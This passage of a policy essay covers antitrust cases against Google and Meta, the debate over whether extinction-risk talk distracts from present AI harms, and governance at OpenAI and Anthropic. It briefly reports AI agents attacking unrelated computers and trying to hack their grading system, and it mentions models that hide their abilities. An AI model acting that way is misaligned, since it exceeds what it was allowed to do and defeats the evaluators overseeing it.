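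Critics think he relied too much on that hope. Kate Brennan, an associate director of AI Now, argued in *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* (2025) that Google is exceptionally well placed to turn its search monopoly into dominance over AI. The Knight-Georgetown Institute objected in *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* that the remedies leave the central problem in place, since Google can still pay tens of billions of dollars a year for default positions. Mehta's strongest answer is that banning these payments would also have hurt Google's partners, including Mozilla, which depends on the money.

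Both sides have appealed. Google wants the whole ruling overturned, and the government wants the payments banned. In May 2026 Mehta refused to pause the data-sharing order during the appeal, partly because the first transfers were still months away, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Judge Keeps Heat on Google Over Search Data Sharing* (2026). When the US Department of Justice filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) on 21 October, six years after the lawsuit began, the appeals court had not scheduled a hearing.

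A second case concerned the technology used to sell advertising space on websites. Google runs both the software that many publishers use to manage that space and AdX, an exchange that auctions it to advertisers. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally tied the two together. The government asked her to make Google sell AdX, the kind of separation Khan favours.

Judge Brinkema refused on 2 September 2026 to order Google to sell its ad exchange. PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* (2026) reports four practical reasons: there was no obvious buyer, appeals would delay a sale for years, small publishers could lose free software, and the market would change during the three to five years a sale would take. She chose rules for Google's conduct instead, which could begin to take effect within a year. The two sides had until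 2 October to propose a final judgment, according to PPC Land's *Digital Content Next says Google must now deliver ad tech fixes* (2026).

The FTC lost its case against Meta. It had argued that Meta monopolised apps for keeping up with friends and family, with Snapchat as its main rival. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg found that Meta also competes with TikTok and YouTube. Posts from friends now account for only 17 percent of the time Americans spend on Facebook and 7 percent of the time they spend on Instagram. Boasberg said the FTC had to prove that Meta holds a monopoly now, regardless of whether it had one when it bought Instagram and WhatsApp. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

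The 2020 deactivation experiment described earlier fits Boasberg's finding, because people who left Instagram put the time they saved into other apps. But strong competition for attention doesn't make the apps safe, and it may give companies a reason to make them more addictive.

Delay hurt the government in all three cases. TikTok's growth weakened the case against Meta, chatbots made Judge Mehta more cautious, and Judge Brinkema doubted that a sale could keep up with the market. A company that can draw out a case for five years may benefit even if it loses, because by then a judge can reasonably doubt that a break-up still fits the problem.

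### Pressure from Washington

European enforcement has become part of a trade dispute, since six of the seven gatekeepers are American. After the EU fined Google €2.95 billion over advertising technology in September 2025, President Trump threatened a trade investigation that could lead to tariffs. That December, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States. The news agency AFP judged that the July 2026 fine against Google risked escalating tensions further (*EU fines Google €890 million, risking U.S. fury*, Digital Journal, 2026).

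The pressure has not stopped the Commission, but it may have slowed its decisions or reduced its fines. Google's decision came 16 months after the preliminary finding, compared with about ten months for Apple and Meta. The Commission was also negotiating with Google over a new results page and trying to satisfy both hotels and comparison sites, which could explain the delay. The low fines could likewise reflect caution about a new law. Outsiders cannot separate these causes without the Commission's internal records.

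### Which tools changed conduct, and how fast

The table measures each case from its formal opening to its latest main result.

| Case | Months | Result | Effect on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite rewards (Digital Services Act) | 3.5 | Binding commitment | Programme withdrawn |
| Apple's browser choice (Digital Markets Act) | 13 | Closed without a fine | Screen redesigned |
| Apple's rules on outside offers (Digital Markets Act) | 13 | €500 million fine | Terms revised, compliance disputed |
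| Meta's use of personal data (Digital Markets Act) | 13 | €200 million fine | New free option nine months later |
| Google search and Play store (Digital Markets Act) | 28 | €890 million fine | New layout in testing, Play terms revised |
| Meta's addictive design (Digital Services Act) | 26 | Preliminary finding | No change required yet |
| Meta's scam advertisements (Digital Services Act) | 31 | Preliminary finding | No change required yet |
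| Google advertising technology (US antitrust) | 43 | Sale refused, conduct rules accepted | Too early to measure |
| FTC against Meta (US antitrust) | 59 | Government lost | None |
| Google search (US antitrust) | 62 | Exclusive contracts banned | Data sharing slow to start |

Specific duties have worked best. An official can open an iPhone and check whether it offers a choice of browsers or count the steps needed to install a rival app store. Companies changed such features within about a year of an investigation, sometimes before any fine. The broader duty to reduce risks to wellbeing leads to long arguments about evidence, and so far it has produced preliminary findings against Meta but no binding order to change its feeds. In their lawsuit over children, American states took about 34 months to win enforceable limits on teenagers' use of Instagram, a little longer than the Commission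 took to reach its preliminary finding on scams.

None of the measured results concerns the main harms in Dubhashi and Lappin's argument. Researchers have counted Firefox users and visits to Google Maps, but they have not shown that either European act made people less depressed, less misinformed or less extreme. If Meta changed its feed in Europe and left it alone somewhere else, researchers could measure these effects with the browser study's method, comparing people in the two places before and after the change.

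## Whether concern about extreme AI risk crowds out concern about present harms

The proposal's fourth and last claim is that attention to extreme AI risk reduces attention to present harms. This became a common complaint in the spring of 2023, when hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and a co-founder of AI Now, dismissed the extinction scenario as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that was hijacking attention from the problem regulators need to solve. *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR* (Wong, 2023) quotes Whittaker and Deborah Raji, an algorithmic bias researcher, who said the story "distracts us from those tractable areas that we could start working on today".

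The science journal *Nature* joined them that June with an editorial, excerpted in the AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. *Nature*'s editors thought the image of an all-powerful machine pushes countries to compete over AI, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They also complained that executives and technologists were dominating the debate while other groups were left out.

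The complaint that concern about extreme AI risk crowds out concern about present harms returned in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, was warning on television that humanity might not survive the next five years, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower AI development. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, replied that constant talk of the end of the world had made AI's existing harms worse. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, told readers to treat AI executives' warnings as a "misdirection play" that hides their reluctance to regulate themselves and holds off government oversight.

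These critics make several claims. One is that people who read about extinction worry less about fraud or discrimination. Another is that legislators, agencies and foundations spend time and money on extreme risk that they would otherwise spend on present harms. Some critics add that AI companies spread fear of extinction to get these results. Any of these claims could be true without the others. A company might try to distract the public and fail, or a legislature might neglect privacy because of a warning from a scientist with no ties to an AI company.

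### What frightening headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extreme AI risk makes the public less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, about either AI as a threat to human survival, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The fourth read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the subject would differ between groups.

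Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be. If extinction headlines distract people from present harms, those who read them should have rated these harms lower than people who read nothing. The table gives the difference between the two groups.

| Rating of AI's present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Corrected p-value |
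|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they corrected the p-values for the number of tests.

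Only one result supports the distraction claim. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance. The larger June experiment did not replicate it, although its participants were all American, while half of those in May were British. The only clear effect was in the opposite direction, in February, when extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing present harms.

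The participants evidently took in the headlines, because reading them raised their ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They still considered present harms more likely, but rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. The impact ratings are hard to take literally, since human extinction would be far worse than biased hiring software. Someone who had already given job losses a 9 out of 10 could rate extinction at most one point higher.

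Rating scales also have a more important limit, which is that they don't make participants choose between dangers. A participant can rate both 9 out of 10, but a newspaper editor has room for only so many stories on the front page. If the editor runs an article about extinction instead of one about welfare algorithms, readers won't learn about the algorithms there. The experiments show that worrying about one danger does not reduce worry about the other, but they cannot show whether the two compete for news coverage, committee hearings or grants.

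The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is much more worried about extinction than most people, called the result "rather definitive" in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*. He also thought it was obvious, because learning a new reason to fear a technology rarely makes its other dangers seem smaller. A commenter pointed out that the study had not tested whether concern about present harms reduces concern about extinction. Another suspected that the result might hold only for people with a superficial interest in AI, since committed members of each camp can be dismissive of the other. Online surveys are least likely to capture these committed members, such as campaigners and policy staff.

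*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes a narrower view than Mowshowitz, treating the experiments as evidence against the idea that extreme AI risk simply distracts individuals from present harms. It leaves open whether concern about extreme risk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants how important other societal issues were, but their article focuses on ratings of AI's own risks and benefits. It therefore doesn't settle whether fear of AI makes people care less about Instagram's effects on teenagers, which is closer to Dubhashi and Lappin's worry.

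Campaigners' experience is another reason to doubt that extinction has captured the public's attention. CFG's *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, written with two other organisations, concludes that messages about existential risk have not mobilised people for long. It reports a test of messages on 1,063 people and recommends talking about jobs and children instead. If this is right, warnings of extinction are too weak to push other worries aside, but they would also win less support for regulation than Tokson, Arbel and Lin hope.

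### What lawmakers and funders did

Legislators and foundations have limited budgets. An essay in the science magazine Undark accepts that society could in theory deal with both kinds of risk, but argues that in practice "money and attention are finite", and that the word "priority" in the extinction statement implies as much.

Raji has described a more specific way this could happen. In the spring of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft called for a new government agency for AI. Raji told Wong that setting one up would take decades, during which AI could become so entrenched that it would be much harder to regulate. Whittaker added that the companies would shape the agency and weaken it. On this account, the fear of extinction does damage by leading politicians to wait for a new institution when they could enforce civil rights and consumer protection laws now. But people who fear extinction aren't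 the only ones who want a new agency. Ramzanali and Lenhart want one to regulate platforms.

The months after the statement offer a rough test of whether concern about extreme risk displaced other concerns. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on privacy, workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference.

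The Bletchley Park summit that November is better evidence for the complaint. Three of its four discussions of risks covered subjects related to extreme risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. This division of labour is reasonable only if those processes and governments do deal with them.

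Foundations also kept funding work on AI's present harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023, raising the yearly amount from $114,000 to about $443,000. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for work on present harms.

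Google search data also show little sign of crowding out. Searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were more common after the extinction warnings than in the months before them, but much of the increase may have come from ChatGPT's popularity, which led people to search for everything to do with AI. After an adjustment for general interest in AI, an increase of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. The adjustment is crude, because a lawsuit or a celebrity's remark could affect several of these searches at once, and people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

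This evidence is weak because nobody knows what would have happened without the warnings. The Algorithmic Justice League, for example, might have received $2 million. Introducing a bill is also easy, and most bills never become law. The search and grant figures end in 2023, well before the larger wave of warnings in 2026.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give the most careful analysis of the claim in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They identify four effects that critics attribute to talk of existential risk: more investment in AI, executives dominating policy debates, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians writing laws about future systems. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

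ChatGPT attracted investors and alarmed people about where AI was heading, which explains why funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction spread. Even if fear of extinction had brought in some of the funding, part of that money could have paid for work on present harms.

On legislation, Swoboda and colleagues point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. He objected partly that it ignored dangers from smaller models. They conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, although they accept that some trade-offs are real. Cleaning bias out of training data, for example, might do nothing about extinction. (One of the authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme AI risk.)

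California has since regulated both extreme AI risk and present harms. In the autumn of 2025, Governor Newsom signed a law that requires developers of the largest models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Two weeks later he signed others that require health warnings on social media and safeguards on companion chatbots. One state cannot settle whether concern about extreme risk crowds out concern about present harms, but California's legislature was able to pass both kinds of law in the same session.

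Arvind Narayanan's change of mind deserves more weight than most opinions on the subject because it went against his own side. Narayanan, a computer scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, co-wrote *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) with Lazar and Howard. After Hoes and Gilardi published their results, he wrote that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument" and had reached this view more than a year earlier. He based it more on politics than on surveys. He thought that since Biden's order, people worried about safety and people worried about ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

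Most of this evidence leaves out platform regulation. Suppose a legislative committee has 20 hearing days a year and spends four on AI's present harms, eight on platforms and eight on other subjects. The next year, after AI extinction risk makes the news, it spends five days on extreme AI risk, five on AI's present harms, four on platforms and six on other subjects. A study that counted only hearings on AI's present harms would show an increase from four days to five and no crowding out, even though hearings on platforms had halved. Data on grants to AI ethics groups and searches for "algorithmic bias" cannot reveal this kind of loss either.

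The enforcement record is a little more informative. In 2026, when the risk of extinction from AI was back in the news, the European Commission fined Google and issued preliminary findings against Meta, and American states won their settlement over teenagers. But officials had opened these cases between 2023 and 2024, and agencies rarely drop a case because the news has changed, so any crowding out would show up first in the cases they decided not to open.

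In a public discussion with Frances Haugen, *Transcript: The Futurist Summit*, Whittaker also said that Congress had failed for 20-odd years to pass a federal privacy law, and pointed to the billions of dollars that large technology companies spend on lobbying as an explanation. Most of that time passed before extinction from AI became a political subject. Fear of AI may have made such a law harder to pass since 2023, but it cannot have been the main obstacle before then.

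*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) warns of a different kind of crowding out, in which a story about AI narrows the range of policies that people consider. It compares three manifesto-style texts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, wants strict international limits. The investor Marc Andreessen wants technology to advance unrestrained, and Gebru's institute wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. The paper argues that people who see AI's course as fixed tend to support extreme remedies or think regulation is futile. Three texts cannot establish how governments behave, but Andreessen's shows that people who want less regulation of any kind also compete to influence politicians. A legislator who abandons an AI audit bill may therefore have been influenced by him rather than by people worried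 about extinction.

### What the companies intend

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026) rejects three versions of the charge that AI companies promote concern about extreme risk for their own benefit. Some critics think companies talk about danger because it makes their products sound powerful and therefore worth buying. Others think the companies want newspapers to write about extinction instead of plagiarism or water use. The most popular version is regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain, for example by letting only a few well-connected companies build AI. Alexander had addressed a similar accusation in a 2018 reply to Ted Chiang.

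Alexander's first piece of evidence is that experts outside the companies are worried too. A 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, found that more than half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 percent or higher, and 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Researchers who worry about AI may have been more willing to respond, but that is unlikely to explain the whole result. Alexander also cites people who were willing to give up money to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

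He also considers what company leaders believed before they had anything to sell. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, he took part in a long written debate about the dangers of superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. These statements are good evidence of sincerity, because Amodei had not yet founded Anthropic and could not have been promoting it.

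Other executives dismiss concern about extinction, which contradicts the idea of an industry-wide plot. Mollman (2023), in *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd’*, reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, considers debates about extinction a distraction from AI's real problems. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on deep learning, now runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried about extinction. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and that many predictions about its future were speculative. Clegg is one of the best-known people to argue for putting present harms first, and he was speaking for the platform firm with the longest record of them. Suspicion about motives therefore applies to both sides, though Meta's interests don't make Clegg's argument wrong, just as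 Amodei's shares in Anthropic don't make him wrong about extinction.

Swoboda and colleagues add that spreading fear would be a risky way to avoid regulation, because frightened voters and politicians tend to want more regulation. They also cite whistleblowers who alleged in 2024 that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted the public to focus on its products' dangers would have had little reason to use such agreements.

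Critics can accept most of this and still object. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, grants that many founders of AI laboratories held these fears from the start, but notes that the fears became urgent again just as the companies were preparing to go public. Barrett cites the computer scientist Cal Newport, who thinks the executives sincerely believe superintelligence is coming and that this belief conveniently relieves them of responsibility for damage their products have already done.

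Holding a view before having a financial interest in it is evidence of honesty, but a careful reader would still want a second opinion, which independent researchers can provide on AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) is a reply to the *Nature* editorial. Price, a philosopher who formerly directed a Cambridge centre on existential risk, argues that people deciding what to do about a new danger should ignore attacks on the motives of those who warn of it, unless the motives affect how credible the warning is. By that rule, a financial interest is a reason to discount what Amodei says about extinction, but not what academics with no stake in an AI company say.

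An executive's sincere concern about AI risk also doesn't show that a policy they support serves the public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate in May 2023 that government intervention would be critical. Days later he said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if the EU's AI rules were too strict, then said it had no plans to leave. An executive can sincerely fear extinction and support creating a regulatory agency in the future, while opposing a rule that would cost the company money next year. Similarly, an agreement among leading companies to slow down AI development could make AI safer and also protect them from competitors, especially if it came with an exemption from antitrust law.

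Barrett proposes judging the executives by what they do. If Amodei thinks companies must slow down, Barrett writes, he should slow down his own. In 2023, the linguist Emily Bender asked the signatories why they were still building something they considered so dangerous. A company can answer that its rivals would carry on without it. The same problem would discourage a social network from blocking teenagers at night on its own. That answer is weaker for measures that cost little, such as more careful testing, and Barrett is right that companies don't need a treaty to adopt those.

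The evidence is therefore strong against a deliberate plot, but only weak against the more modest charge that companies benefit from a fear they sincerely hold. Philip Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* overstates the case when it describes the extinction story as imposed by the AI industry itself. Academics were telling that story before most of today's AI companies existed.

### Reasons to expect the two concerns to help each other

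People who reject the trade-off usually begin with rules that would address both present harms and extreme risks. Tokson and colleagues give the example of red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its failures. The same testers can check whether a model produces abuse, how easily users can manipulate it and how much dangerous information it contains. Making companies liable for the damage their models do would encourage careful testing, whatever the type of damage. Legislators can also amend an existing law to deal with a new threat more easily than they can pass a new one.

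Some critics of extinction talk agree that work on present harms and work on extreme risks overlap, but they would start with present harms. Barrett thinks the best way to prepare for the worst outcomes is to guard against cyberattacks, disinformation and fraud now, and he would use that experience to design emergency measures for shutting AI down. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* likewise suggests that focusing on present concerns could help against longer-term existential risks. Brauner and Chan reach a similar conclusion in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, although they work on AI safety themselves.

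Swoboda and colleagues examine the argument that any AI catastrophe would result from ordinary human failings, such as recklessness, greed and careless regulation, so correcting those failings would make special work on extinction unnecessary. They reply that someone has to study catastrophes to find out which failings matter most. A rule against fraudulent advertisements, for instance, doesn't give anyone a reason to develop tests for a model that hides its abilities.

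In a 2019 article on bridging near-term and long-term concerns, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed to path dependence, warning in a passage Price quotes that future decisions "might be heavily constrained by decisions made now". If a government lets companies keep their test results secret while AI is fairly weak, it may struggle to end that secrecy once the companies are richer and their contracts depend on it. Giving researchers a right to inspect recommendation algorithms could set a useful precedent for inspecting more dangerous systems.

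In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas made a more political argument, based on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same decision for different reasons. One legislator might vote for independent audits of AI because she fears discrimination, and another because he fears biological weapons. They don't have to agree on which danger is greater. The agreement could break down when officials decide what the auditors should test first, but by then the law would exist and both legislators would have a reason to defend its budget.

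The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether the two kinds of harm are separate. She distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI, from an accumulative one, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and loss of trust gradually weaken society until a shock causes it to collapse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that present AI systems could worsen other existential risks. For example, a future pandemic could kill far more people if feeds full of false claims had left them unwilling to believe health officials.

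If Kasirzadeh is right, regulating platforms is also a way to prevent catastrophe. But the experiments on Facebook and X found small or mixed political effects, far short of social collapse, and the 2022 paper proposes mechanisms without estimating their likelihood. Anyone who finds superintelligence too speculative to act on should be equally cautious about the claim that platforms could lead to social collapse.

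The two movements can also damage each other, and concern about present harms may hinder work on extreme risk. Mowshowitz complained that Republicans' dislike of AI ethics had made even the word "safety" toxic in Washington, so that people worried about extinction struggled to get a hearing. The movements' remedies sometimes conflict too. Strict central control of powerful AI might prevent its misuse, but it would give more power to the few companies or governments in charge, and AI Now considers that concentration the central problem. More funding for both movements would not resolve this disagreement.

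Even so, there are signs of common ground. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, published in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs in September 2026, combines the fear of extinction with an attack on the power of private companies. The programme Whittaker described to Malay Mail (2023) consists of privacy laws and labour organising by the people most at risk, and neither would stop anyone from testing models for dangerous abilities.

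### When staff and time run short

Shared rules reduce scarcity without removing it. The number of people an agency needs for two tasks is

staff for both = staff for A + staff for B − staff whose work serves both

Suppose an agency needs six engineers to check AI models for fraud and discrimination, and six to check whether the models help people build weapons. If four engineers' work serves both checks, because they arrange access to the models and build the testing software, the agency needs eight engineers instead of twelve. If it has fewer than eight, it still has to choose between the checks.

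Platform regulation overlaps less with AI safety. Engineers who check whether Apple lets rival app stores work properly learn little about whether a chatbot can design a virus. If only one engineer's work served both purposes, the agency would need eleven people, so an office of ten would be too small. The arguments that work on present harms complements work on extreme risk are therefore most convincing when AI causes those harms, and less convincing for the choice that Dubhashi and Lappin posed.

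Some platform rules overlap more with AI oversight than others. Officials who examine how Instagram's recommendation algorithm affects children need access to internal experiments, people who understand machine learning, and the power to question a company's own risk assessment. They would need the same things to supervise an AI developer. Price argues similarly that limited research money is a reason to study short-term and long-term risks together, because separate specialists may duplicate each other's work.

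Legislative time is harder to share between present harms and extreme risks. A single bill can cover both with fewer debates and votes than separate bills, but it gives opponents more reasons to reject it, and if it fails, both sets of measures fail. President Biden's executive order on AI covered both discrimination and catastrophic risks, and President Trump revoked all of it in January 2025. California's legislature passed separate bills, so Governor Newsom could veto the 2024 bill on catastrophic risks without losing the ones on deepfakes.

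A legislature short of time and staff could start with measures that need little of either, such as protecting employees who report serious dangers. The same law can cover a Meta researcher with evidence of harm to children and an OpenAI engineer with evidence that a model is dangerous, and the responsible agency needs engineers only once someone comes forward.

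## The AI companies as a test case

Frontier AI companies face the same temptation as the social network in the earlier example. They collect the revenue from a powerful model, while other people suffer most of the harm if it goes wrong. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic expected this problem, and both companies adopted unusual governance structures meant to let someone put safety ahead of profit. Their record is therefore a test of how far corporate governance can restrain a company without help from the law.

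### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns, at 100 times their stake for the earliest investors. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. The board's directors had a duty to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, and most of them owned no shares. On paper, OpenAI had avoided both of Meta's problems: a founder nobody can overrule and directors who must put stockholders first.

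OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

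The directors had full legal authority, but they could not run an AI company without its staff. Many employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion.

The episode is an imperfect test of whether a board can stop a dangerous product. A law firm's review concluded in 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust rather than concern about product safety. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. The directors also explained their decision badly, and they might have kept the support of more staff if they had published evidence for it.

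### Restructuring OpenAI, and Anthropic's trust

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up control of the business. Former employees and others objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, examined the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI decided that the nonprofit would keep control.

Under the version it completed that October, the business became a public benefit corporation and removed the caps on investors' returns. The nonprofit received about 26 percent of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The strongest protections came from the attorneys general, who could have blocked the deal. They required that directors consider only the mission on safety and security matters and that a committee of the nonprofit be able to stop a release. At first, almost the same people sat on both boards,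 which made the nonprofit a weaker check than the rules suggest.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has been a public benefit corporation from early on, so its directors must balance profit against other people's interests. But under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue to enforce that duty. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares. A special class of stock was designed to let them choose a growing number of directors and eventually a majority. The trust also depends on stockholders, because a large enough majority of them can change it without the trustees' consent.

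AI companies have found it easier to change their promises about conduct than their constitutions. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. It argued that stopping would achieve little while its rivals carried on.

### Outsiders with employee-like access

In the autumn of 2026 both companies let in outside assessors. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of the evaluator METR would have employee-like access. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information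 and ask for delays.

METR's work at Anthropic has already been useful. METR judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help others speed up too. That may be a good reason, but it means readers have to take METR's word for its conclusions.

Bank examiners work for a regulator that can fine a bank or order it to stop a practice. METR can only publish its findings, and the companies could end the arrangement. These assessors therefore provide the kind of outside information that was missing when regulators tried to supervise Meta, but they have no authority over the companies.

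### The September dispute

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September 2026, after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. In posts that had more than 110 million views within days, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (Stoller, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that most of his colleagues agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone. Hubinger put the odds at 10 percent within a decade.

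Three days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI was helping to build its successors, so progress had sped up sharply since the summer. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

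Amodei proposed that each company admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a deal with authoritarian states. He acknowledged that some coordination among companies was "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together.

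The critics came from both left and right. Matt Stoller, who writes about monopolies, had published his essay the day before Amodei's. He accepted that AI was improving and that some dangerous events had happened, but accused executives of engineering a panic just as Anthropic prepared to go public. He thought letting the people who build AI decide how it is governed was a more immediate danger. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race.

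The economist George Stigler argued that established companies often welcome regulation because it hurts newcomers more. The conservative commentator Ann Coulter applied his argument to AI safety rules in *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!* (2026). Europe's privacy law seems to have hurt newcomers more, but lawmakers can exempt small firms. California's law on catastrophic risk puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

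Federal officials were suspicious too. The Trump administration described the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted safety rules and antitrust exemptions at once, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. A company can consistently want both, since it may think its industry needs rules and also fear a lawsuit if it cooperates before they exist. But Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, because an exemption would benefit the companies even without the rules.

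Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption request "a ruse". They would instead set terms for how AI companies hold safety talks, as a stopgap until Washington provides real leadership. This would keep antitrust law in force while companies discuss dangers. However, Amodei wants the companies to be able to agree to stop work, which is much harder to defend in court than exchanging warnings about a dangerous capability.

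### Why one company does not slow down alone

Suppose two companies share a market worth $100 billion in profit, and each can race or slow down. If both make the same choice, each earns $50 billion. A company that races alone earns $80 billion and leaves its rival $20 billion. The chance of a catastrophe is 2 percent if both slow down, 6 percent if one races and 10 percent if both race, and a catastrophe would cost each company $300 billion. Each company's expected payoff is

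profit − chance of catastrophe × the company's own loss

The table gives the payoffs in billions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 44, 44 | 2, 62 |
| **A races** | 62, 2 | 20, 20 |

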